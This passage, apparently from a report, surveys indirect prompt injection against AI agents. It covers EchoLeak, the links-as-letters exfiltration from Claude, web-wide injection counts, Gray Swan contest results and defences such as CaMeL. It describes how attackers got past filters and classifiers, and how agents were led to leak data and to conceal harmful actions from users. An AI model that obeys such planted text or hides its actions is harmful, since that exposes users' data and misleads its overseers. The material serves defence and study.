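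The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports a demonstration of this third kind of attack. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, and in up to 80% of his attempts it ran an attacker's code. The attack exploited the model's refusal to run a ready-made program that the attacker had supplied, so caution at one step didn't make the whole task safe. The 80% is the top of the range for one researcher's attack and is weak evidence of how often ordinary hostile pages succeed.

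A chatbot's memory can prolong the harm. In a test program built by Greshake's team, the model saved part of an injection in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, and then it began following the injection again. Chu (2026) warns in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a document found in a routine search could affect an unrelated task weeks later. By then, the technician would have little reason to suspect a forum post.

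### EchoLeak, the email that needed no click

The best-known case of data theft by injection used an email rather than a web page, but it worked the same way. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak some of that material by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak.

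*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack that starts with an email to a company's employee. The attacker has no account at the company and can't ask its Copilot questions. The employee doesn't have to click on anything in the email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with other documents. Following the email's instructions, it adds an image to its answer and puts confidential details from the context into the image's address. The employee's program automatically tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker. The employee might see a broken image at most, because the email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email.

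Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps. One program looked for injections in incoming text, another removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited which sites images could load from. To get past them, Aim's researchers worded the email as though it were meant for a human reader, wrote the link in a form that the second program didn't recognise, and sent the image request through a Microsoft service that the browser rule allowed.

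EchoLeak had to get past all three defenses, which took more skill than just writing a malicious instruction in an email. Only the first failure involved the model's difficulty with instructions, while the last two were ordinary programming oversights that a vendor can find and repair.

Microsoft finished repairing the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft said that no attacker had obtained users' data.

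SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) calls EchoLeak the first known AI exploit to require no action by the victim. This is easier to defend than Reddy and Gujral's claim that it was the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. Their claim is too strong because only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, and Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people had reported similar leaks since April 2023.

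### Spelling out a name in links

A 2026 case started from a web page. Claude can remember things from earlier conversations and use a tool to open web pages, so Anthropic had to stop hostile pages from using the tool to extract those memories. When Anthropic released a version of the tool for developers, it warned that using the tool with both untrusted text and sensitive data could lead to leaks (Willison, 2025).

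As protection, Anthropic set a fixed rule that Claude could open a web address only if the user had typed it or the search tool had returned it. A hostile page could contain instructions for Claude to build a new address containing the user's name, but ordinary software would block that address even if Claude tried to open it.

Ayush Paul found an exception, which Willison (2026) described in July. Claude could also open links on a page it had already fetched. Paul's website appeared to need the visitor's identity and offered a separate link for each letter. Claude only had to choose among these links, without building an address itself, and the website's log recorded its choices in order.

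A choice among 26 equally likely links conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, which is enough for one letter, so a ten-letter surname takes only ten choices. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. His website showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing wrong.

Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay him a reward. It then stopped the tool from following links found inside fetched pages. This completely blocks Paul's method, but it makes the tool less useful because Claude can no longer use it to follow links from page to page through a website. The change also doesn't stop a hostile page from influencing the answer.

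### What does it cost to attack by text?

An attacker who uses text doesn't need to find a memory error, compare patches or get an exploit working on several versions of a program. Greshake's team argued in 2023 that injection takes less technical skill and money than other attacks on AI models, and almost no knowledge of the model. The attacker may not need access to the victim's systems either, because the victim's chatbot fetches the page.

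The attacker does need the page to be retrieved and obeyed. For a page aimed at anybody who asks about a subject, the expected profit is roughly

profit = questions asked × chance of retrieval × chance of obedience × value per success − cost of the page

Suppose people ask chatbots 10,000 questions about a product, and a hostile page costs $50 to write and host. If the chatbots retrieve the page for 1% of the questions and follow its instructions in 2% of those cases, the attacker succeeds twice. At $100 per success, the profit is $150. These numbers are invented, but the 2% is plausible, since Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found rates of up to 8% for smaller models. If the chatbots retrieve the page for half the questions, the profit rises to $9,950. If the vendors then reduce the 2% to 0.01%, the profit falls to zero.

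Retrieval is a real obstacle. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied systems that search by meaning. These turn the question and every document into lists of numbers, u and v, and score each document by

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A score near 1 means that the document and the question point in nearly the same direction, so they are usually about the same thing. The system passes the few highest-scoring documents to the model. A bare malicious command has little to do with what people ask, so it gets a low score. Chang's team tested this on 11 standard document collections, and the systems never retrieved ordinary malicious text in response to natural questions.

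The researchers then added a short passage tuned to a particular question, and the systems retrieved the text almost every time. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question, so an attacker who could guess what people would ask could cover 100 questions for $21. The method worked without access to the documents already in the collection or to the inner workings of the search model.

The tests used fixed collections, so they don't show that $0.21 would buy a place in Google's results. A public search engine also considers factors such as a website's reputation and who links to it, and search companies have had decades of practice at stopping attackers from manipulating their rankings. In the tests by Zhou's team at Google, planted pages reached the top ten results in 85% to 94% of cases, depending on the search method, before the researchers added a filter. Those pages followed a few patterns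 that the researchers had constructed, so real attackers' pages could do better or worse.

Email is easier for an attacker who wants one particular victim, because the sender chooses who receives it. In one of Chang's tests, a user asked a general question about emails on a common topic, and a single planted email made a system based on GPT-4o send out secret login keys in more than 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, but retrieval happens before the model reads anything, so a stronger model doesn't make it harder to get the planted email retrieved.

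Attackers can open an account with the same chatbot and test their text on it, much as they can test an exploit on a private copy of Ferry. But the chatbot runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor may notice the attempts. The vendor can also change the model at any time, so a text that worked one day may fail the next. An exploit for an old version of Ferry, by contrast, keeps working on every server that still runs that version.

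### A route can be closed, the weakness can't

Once a vendor has a fix ready, it can close a particular route of attack much faster than the hospital can patch Ferry. Microsoft needed three to five months to repair EchoLeak, but the repair then protected every customer at once, without anyone having to install it. No customer could stay exposed by delaying an update, as the accountants did when they left Ferry unpatched for a year and a half. Attackers also had no new version of the program to compare with the old one, because the code never left Microsoft's servers.

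But according to Willison, vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the path that the data took, which leaves the model able to obey the next hostile page. In May 2026, almost a year after EchoLeak became public, researchers showed that another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, could leak files when a user opened a message from the agent. The message contained images that loaded from an outside website, so the data left by much the same route as in EchoLeak.

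Lists of approved websites have failed in a similar way. By default, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain sites, including Anthropic's own file service. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Each of these gaps can be fixed individually, but there are many of them because almost any useful connection to the outside world can carry data.

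Vendors also train models to disobey hostile text, apparently with some success. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in the summer of 2026, none of 720 injection attempts worked against its newest models in Claude Code, though Willison wants more independent confirmation. Such resistance makes attacks less profitable, but testing can't guarantee that no wording would work, the way a parameterised query guarantees that input won't be run as SQL.

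Sometimes the vendor doesn't regard the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic told Rehberger that Claude Code was working as designed. In November 2025 Google listed data leaks through injection as a known issue in Antigravity, its coding tool, so people who reported them got no reward, although the company was working on fixes. Security teams could look up EchoLeak by its CVE number, but a behaviour that the vendor considers intended may never get one, and the hospital's vulnerability scanner won't find it.

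The hospital could create the problem itself by connecting a web search tool from one company to a server inventory from another. Its chatbot may then meet all three of Willison's conditions even though neither product does alone, and neither company would have anything to patch.

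## How common are such pages, and how often do models obey them?

Few pages on the public web contain instructions for AI systems, and most of those instructions are crude. In the most detailed survey, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts.

Most of the pages, about 9,700, came from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That is roughly one in every 120,000 addresses searched. The team also looked for more examples with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers. 54 templates cover 95% of the injections, and the most common one appears 3,504 times, which means far fewer than 15,387 people can have written them.

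| Where the injection was | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 1,640 |
| The page itself, including comments and data for search engines | 7,216 | 403 |
| Site-wide files, such as the list of pages for search engines | 284 | 13 |

An HTTP header is a line of information, such as the date, that a server sends ahead of a page. Browsers don't display headers, and software that extracts a page's text leaves them out. The injections in headers, about half of the total, can therefore affect a chatbot only if its software passes the server's complete response to the model. Most of the others are also hidden from human visitors. The team could confirm that only 236 of the 15,387 were visible on the screen.

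The team also sorted the injections by aim. An injection can have more than one, so the rows overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI system produce nonsense or break down | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing the content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override other instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
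| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari's team classes the first row as offensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both the first and second rows. Much of the supposed sabotage therefore looks like website owners trying to spoil their content for the programs that collect it. The third row is mostly defensive too. A sign-up form, for instance, may contain an instruction for AI systems to include a certain word, which reveals that an AI filled it in. Clearly hostile text is much rarer. Besides the 13 attempts at data theft, 157 injections were meant to trigger a destructive command, such as one that deletes a database.

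The forum post about Ferry would also be an unusual case. Website owners had put 78% of the injections in their own content, and users had posted only 1.4%. The 1.4% figure is probably too low, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and so misses most social media.

### What a search for known phrases misses

Khodayari's team searched a billion pages for phrases and patterns from known injections. This method misses injections that use unfamiliar wording, are in a language other than English, or are inside a picture. It also misses pages that show their hostile text only to AI visitors, as Ayush Paul's website did with Claude. Attackers who take such precautions are probably the more serious ones, so the search may have missed the most dangerous pages in particular. The team rightly calls its count a lower bound.

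It is hard to find out how many injections the count misses. Someone reading a random sample of pages by hand would have to read 120,000 of them, on average, to find a single injection, even of the obvious kind.

Many of the injections seem to last. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had the injection in the older copy. This figure leaves out injections that were removed before October 2025. When the team checked again in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

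### What 13 models did with real injections

Khodayari's team picked 100 different injections at random and took one page containing each. They asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. They then read all the answers to see whether the model had followed the injection.

| What the model received | Injection obeyed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text extracted from the page | 3.9% | 0.7% |
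| HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A snapshot of the page's structure as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

A model that reads HTML can often tell that a sentence comes from a comment or an invisible element. Plain text lacks those clues, so the sentence looks like part of the article. The team warns that the rates for HTML and full responses are low partly because some runs failed when the code was too long for the model. But even if models had obeyed in 8% of the failed HTML runs, as small models did on plain text, the rate for HTML would be only about 2.7%.

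Larger models did better. The two closed-source models, which outsiders can use but not download, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs. All five were among their 200 runs on plain text, a rate of 2.5%. They also pointed out the injection in a quarter of all their runs, while small models did so in 5%. In six runs, though, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates could understate how often models obey injections they see, since an injection in a header can't reach a model that receives only the page's plain text. They are also a poor measure of harm, because following a page's instruction to answer in German counts as obeying, and the models had no tools to do anything worse.

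### Google's scan and the cases from security companies

In April 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. It searched for known prompt-injection phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and had people check the results. Most of the first matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The real injections were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business, and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

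Google found few attempts to steal data, and the example it published appears to be a website owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the theft methods that researchers had made public in 2025. Some pages told AI systems to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work.

The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish how many cases it started from. A rise from 25 to 33 cases could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be hard to explain by chance unless a few websites had copied one text onto hundreds of pages. Without the starting number, the figure is weak evidence of a trend. It is also the most recent evidence from either scan, because the November 2026 version of Khodayari's study still uses pages from October 2025.

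Unit 42 and the security company Forcepoint have described individual pages whose creators had worse intentions. Forcepoint and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, both sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42 found 24 injection attempts on the scam page for "military glasses", hidden by different methods so that at least one might get past a filter. Another site impersonated a betting company and had visible text at the bottom of the page instructing AI systems to recommend it as the only trustworthy source. A third tried to make an agent sign its user up for a paid plan.

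Unit 42 grades cases by what the page's creator wanted to happen, so an instruction to delete a database is "critical" even if no AI system would carry it out. This is a reasonable way to sort motives, but it can make a list of clumsy attempts look more serious than it is.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes two Forcepoint cases that involve money. One page contained a complete PayPal transaction with step-by-step instructions for agents that can make payments, and another was designed to direct payments to a donation link. A third text, which turned up in many places, looked like a test of which AI systems would respond. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint suspects organised tools because several websites use the same templates. That is possible, but website owners also copy such lines from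 each other, and Khodayari's team found heavy reuse without any sign of coordination.

### A contest with 272,000 attempts

Determined attackers do more damage. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

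The contest had 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was doing an ordinary job, like sorting email or fixing a program, and the contestant could write one piece of what the agent read, such as the body of an email, a code comment or an advert beside a web page. The agents could use tools for tasks like shopping and home automation, run commands, or operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Contestants ranged from beginners to experts, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

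An attempt normally counted as a success only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the answer revealed it.

| Model | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
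| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

Dziemian's team describes these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because contestants had information that a real attacker writing a web page usually lacks. They could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew the exact action to aim for and saw the agent's response to each attempt.

The secrecy rule, by contrast, lowers the measured success rates because it excludes harmful actions that the model didn't conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% and concealed it in a quarter of those. A thief who already has the data may not mind if the user finds out, so for such an attacker the 16% and 2% figures are the relevant ones.

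General ability doesn't explain the differences between models well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but one followed injected instructions nearly twice as often as the other. Training against injections probably matters more. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools such as email and shopping, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

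The team then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

These models are old, and most ran without the step-by-step reasoning that might have helped them. In the reruns, 30% of the attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and a new three-week contest with larger prizes. The new contest tests agents inside the software that customers use, so its results should be closer to real conditions.

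### One attempt or a hundred

Reported attack success rates for Opus 4.5 differ considerably. Some come from the contest, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports others from a Gray Swan benchmark.

| What the figure measures | Rate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All contest attempts, including the bad ones | 0.5% |
| Rerun of contest attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
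| One "very strong" attack in the benchmark | 4.7% |
| At least one success in 10 such attacks | 33.6% |
| Contest scenarios in which anybody succeeded | 35% |
| At least one success in 100 benchmark attacks | 63% |

The first three differ mainly in how good the attacks were, while the others also depend on how many times the attacker could try. Repeated attempts make it more likely that at least one succeeds, as with the attempts to exploit Ferry. If a model resists 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

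In practice, attempts are seldom independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the same formula predicts a success rate of 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100, but the benchmark's measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. In more than half of the cases where the first 10 attempts failed, the next 90 failed too. Success in the contest was also less common than the formula predicts. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 in each. At 0.5% per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in 80% of the scenarios, but contestants succeeded in only 13 of the 37.

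The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent can never be fooled in half of its tasks and is fooled 2% of the time in the rest. Its average rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a randomly chosen task succeeds is 43%, not the 63% expected if every task had a 1% rate. An attacker who learns from each failure has a higher chance of success.

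Every chatbot that reads a public web page reads the same text. When Dziemian's team reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A hostile page that works once will therefore probably work on many later visits by the same model, and a page that fails will mostly keep failing. Until the vendor changes the model or the author changes the page, a thousand visits are closer to one test of the page's wording than to a thousand independent tests.

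### The companies' own tests

When AI companies release a new model, they publish a system card, a long document about the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards are the main source of data on how often injections succeed, which depends heavily on the agent's task. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding task in February 2026. When the same model operated a screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards.

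Attack success rates fell sharply over the following months. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in July. In Gray Swan's more general test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

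Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a good result, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. If 2.3% of such scenarios had a weakness that the testers could find, a random set of 129 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). For the 720 failed attempts against Claude Code earlier in the summer, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.4%, if those attempts were independent. Neither limit applies to an attacker who uses a method the testers didn't think of.

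Comparable figures from the other large companies are harder to find. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent rates. The Decoder reports that attacks in the Opus 4.5 benchmark succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic published that comparison and had an interest in the result, but its models also came out ahead in the contest. Google's models have improved as well. When Dziemian's team reran attacks from the contest, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of these models are at least a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to OpenAI's and Google's current models.

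### Why the surveys look so much milder

The surveys measure the injections already on web pages, not what determined people can achieve in a contest. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) placed purpose-written injections in invented technical documents, and three small open models obeyed them between 84% and 90% of the time. Khodayari's small models obeyed real web injections in at most 8% of runs, so skilled wording may raise the rate about tenfold, though the tasks and the definitions of success also differed.

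In the same study, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, succeeded 10.7% of the time overall. Four types of attack, including data theft, succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one other type must have succeeded far more often. A low overall rate can therefore hide a serious weakness to one kind of attack.

Today's injections pose little danger to someone whose agent reads ordinary pages. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would meet a known type of injection about every four months. If it obeyed 2.5% of them, it would obey one about every 14 years, and most of those injections would only spoil an answer. Even if the surveys missed 99 out of every 100 injections, the agent would obey one about every seven weeks. Real agents don't read pages at random, but injections are rarer on the most popular websites, which probably reduces the risk.

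A targeted organisation can't rely on that calculation. Its attacker would write a page or an email for one agent, test the wording beforehand and try again after each failure. The rates from contests and system cards are a better guide in this case, and they are high for older or smaller models. So far, hardly anyone seems to have put text of that quality on public web pages. The surveys would be bad at finding it, but Google didn't see even published theft methods in use, which suggests that by early 2026 most attackers either weren't interested or had easier ways to make money.

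## Can a chatbot be protected from the text it reads?

An organisation can limit the damage from hostile text, but nobody has found a way to make a model reliably ignore such text. Some defences try to stop the model from following instructions in the text, by marking or cleaning the text, training the model, or screening its inputs and outputs. Others limit what the model can do if it follows them anyway.

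How strong a defence looks depends heavily on the test. A fixed test uses attacks written without the defence in mind, so a defence can pass by recognising familiar wording. In an adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defence works, tries a text, looks at the result and revises the text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences this way, using automated methods and a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original tests of most of them had found success rates near zero.

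### Marking or cleaning the text

The easiest defence is to show the model which text comes from outside. In one version, spotlighting, the software puts markers around the forum post about Ferry and tells the model what they mean. In another, prompt sandwiching, it repeats the technician's question after the post, in case the post has diverted the model from it.

Both defences rely on a reminder to keep the model on its task. But the reminder is just more text in the same context, and an attacker can present the hostile command as a step needed for that task. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

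Software can also remove suspicious passages before the model reads them. Removing text that human visitors can't see would be a sensible start, since most of the injections Khodayari's team found on the web were hidden, but an attacker can get around this by putting the instructions in visible text. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much because, as David C points out, there are endless ways to reword a command.

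A more ambitious cleaner, *MINE* (2026), removes passages that seem out of place in a document. Its developers tested it with an attack that planted two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. The attack succeeded 61% and 80% of the time against two defences that rely on reminders or instructions, and more than 97% of the time when the documents were longer. Two other defences kept the attack's success rate low only by discarding the document, so the model answered just 6% and 10% of the questions correctly. *MINE* did best, but its developers also designed the attack, and outsiders might find a better one.

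### Training the model to rank instructions

A company can train its model to put the user's instructions above any in a web page. Nasr and colleagues found that a model trained this way often learns to resist only attacks like those in its training examples, rather than learning a general rule. One such model, MetaSecAlign, obeyed 2% of the attacks in a fixed test and 96% of the adaptive ones. They suggest, based on experience with image-recognition models, that this method works better when an attacker keeps inventing new attacks during training.

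OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser to resist successful attacks found by another model. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this attacking model writes an injection, tests it on a simulated copy of the agent and revises it based on the result. In one case, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacking model has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders don't, so OpenAI has an advantage in finding attacks first. But the announcement doesn't report how often attacks succeeded before and after the training.

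### Screening what goes in and out

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can check a web page before the chatbot reads it, or check an action before the chatbot carries it out. A classifier is easy to add to an existing product, but like the chatbot, it can be fooled by suitable wording.

| Classifier | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
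| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | 71% |

In these tests by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker could see the classifier's verdict and confidence score. Someone posting on a forum usually sees neither, so real attacks would probably succeed less often. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notices, and a classifier strict enough to block them would also block much harmless text. Because hostile pages are so rare, even a small error rate can block many more good pages than hostile ones. If one page in 120,000 contains an injection and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of good pages, it blocks about 1,200 good pages for every hostile one it could catch.

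A defence called MELON checks the model's actions instead. It runs the model a second time on the same retrieved text but replaces the user's request with a harmless one. If the model attempts the same action in both runs, the text probably prompted it. The adaptive search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

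Ordinary code makes a better screen when it has something exact to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers hid secrets in a chatbot's instructions and let an AI attacker work on nine set-ups for hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked, but one that used code to check each answer before showing it to the user had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The hospital could use such a check for passwords and server names, but no code can check whether a summary is accurate.

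### Have newer defences held up?

Defences still do much worse against adaptive attacks, though the gap is not always as large as in 2025. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares a range of defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On another small model the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

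A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method, tried an adaptive attack that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper rightly treats this as a failed test rather than as evidence that the defences work, and leaves the question open.

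The best recent evidence on leading models comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In it, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's public contest now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that work in teams, share notes and improve on each other's best attempts. In 100 invented scenarios, this attacker could reliably trick even models that had looked robust in the contest. Freely downloadable models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed very little resistance, although they do well on tests of general ability.

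The attacker's goal in these tests was a harmless but irrelevant action, such as making an agent that was booking a tutoring session also record somebody's health readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse to steal data only because it recognises theft, and would still follow a stranger's instructions to do something else. The models might well have resisted more often if the goal had been theft. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that surround Google's models in real products. But every model they tested became much less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack, so stronger models may improve the attacks as well as the defence.

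### Asking the user first

An agent can stop and ask the user before it does something serious. Atlas does this before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This defence works only if the user reads the request, understands it and notices what is wrong.

People get tired of such questions. If an agent asked for approval 50 times a day and one request in 5,000 were harmful, the technician would see a harmful one about every 100 working days, after clicking "yes" thousands of times. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email while jet-lagged.

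Asking the user for approval works better when the requests are rare and specific. The technician expects the agent to use email, so "Allow email?" tells them little, while "Send the list of servers to this outside address?" gives them a chance to spot the attack. The software should take the address and file name from the action itself, because a model that has followed a hostile page's instructions might also describe the action misleadingly.

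Asking the user to confirm actions also fails when data can leave through something nobody counts as an action. In EchoLeak, Copilot leaked data when the user's program loaded an image, so a confirmation request for outgoing emails would not have appeared.

### Fewer permissions and the Rule of Two

A more dependable approach is to limit beforehand what the chatbot could do if it fully obeyed a stranger. David C passes on the principle that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger on a forum can't read the hospital's server list, so by this principle a chatbot reading the stranger's post shouldn't have access to it either.

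Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes text that outsiders may have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may have any two of these in one session, meaning a continuous piece of work that starts with a fresh context. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or another reliable check. The list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but it also covers an agent that deletes files without sending anything out.

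The hospital could split the technician's assistant into three versions.

| Version | Strangers' text | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes and outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about the hospital's servers | Yes | Yes | No, unless a person approves |
| Does research on the open web | Yes | No | Yes |
| Installs updates | No, only verified material from the vendor | Yes | Yes |

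Meta also allows a one-way switch within a session. The agent could first research Ferry on the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens the server list. It might still be following a hostile page's instructions, but it could no longer send the list anywhere.

A manager can apply the rule without understanding how the model works, which is its main attraction. But the rule counts properties within one session, and an agent with a memory can carry hostile text into the next. If the web version saves a note that the installing version later reads, the note has to count as a stranger's text. Tests are unlikely to reveal this problem. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey of 116 papers covers attacks that persist across sessions. Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't address false answers.

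### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") lets an agent read text from strangers, use private data and take actions in a single task. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models with an ordinary program between them.

Suppose the technician asks, "Summarise this forum page about Ferry and email the summary to Sam," and includes the page's address. Sam is a colleague in the hospital's address book. The page contains a hidden instruction to email the server list to whoever posted it.

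#### A plan from the request alone

The first model, the planner, sees the technician's request and a list of available tools. It does not see the page. From the request it writes a short program, which might look like this:

```
page    = open_page(address_from_request)
summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
send_email(to="Sam", body=summary)
```

The words "page" and "summary" are placeholders that are still empty. The planner specifies what will happen to their contents without ever receiving them, so the hidden instruction cannot change the plan.

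#### A reader without tools

An ordinary program called an interpreter now runs the plan one line at a time. It fetches the page and gives it to the second model, the reader. The reader may well follow the hidden instruction, but it has no access to email or the server list. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores under the name "summary". If that text contains a command to email the server list, the interpreter keeps it as text and does not run it.

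Willison had proposed this division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti's team found a gap in it. Suppose the technician asks the agent to email the summary to "the contact person named on the page". The plan is still correct and contains no added action, but the reader has to supply the address, and a hostile page can make it supply the attacker's.

#### Rules on where data may flow

CaMeL closes this gap by attaching labels, which it calls capabilities, to every value. The labels record where the value came from and who may read it.

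| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's address | The technician's request and the address book | Hospital staff |
| The page and its summary | A stranger | Anybody |
| The server list | The hospital | IT staff |

When the program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both:

readers(combined text) = readers(first text) ∩ readers(second text)

The symbol ∩ means "those in both groups", so a report that combines the forum page with the server list is for IT staff only.

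Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against rules the hospital has written. A rule for email might require that the recipient be allowed to read the text and that the address come from a trusted source. The original request passes, because the technician named Sam as the recipient and anybody may read a summary of a public page. If the address came from the page, the interpreter would stop and ask the technician. If the email also contained the server list, the interpreter would refuse to send it to anybody outside the IT department.

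The check is ordinary code that compares labels, so no wording on the page can override it. CaMeL is therefore much more like a parameterised query than like defences meant to improve the model's judgement.

### Results and remaining gaps

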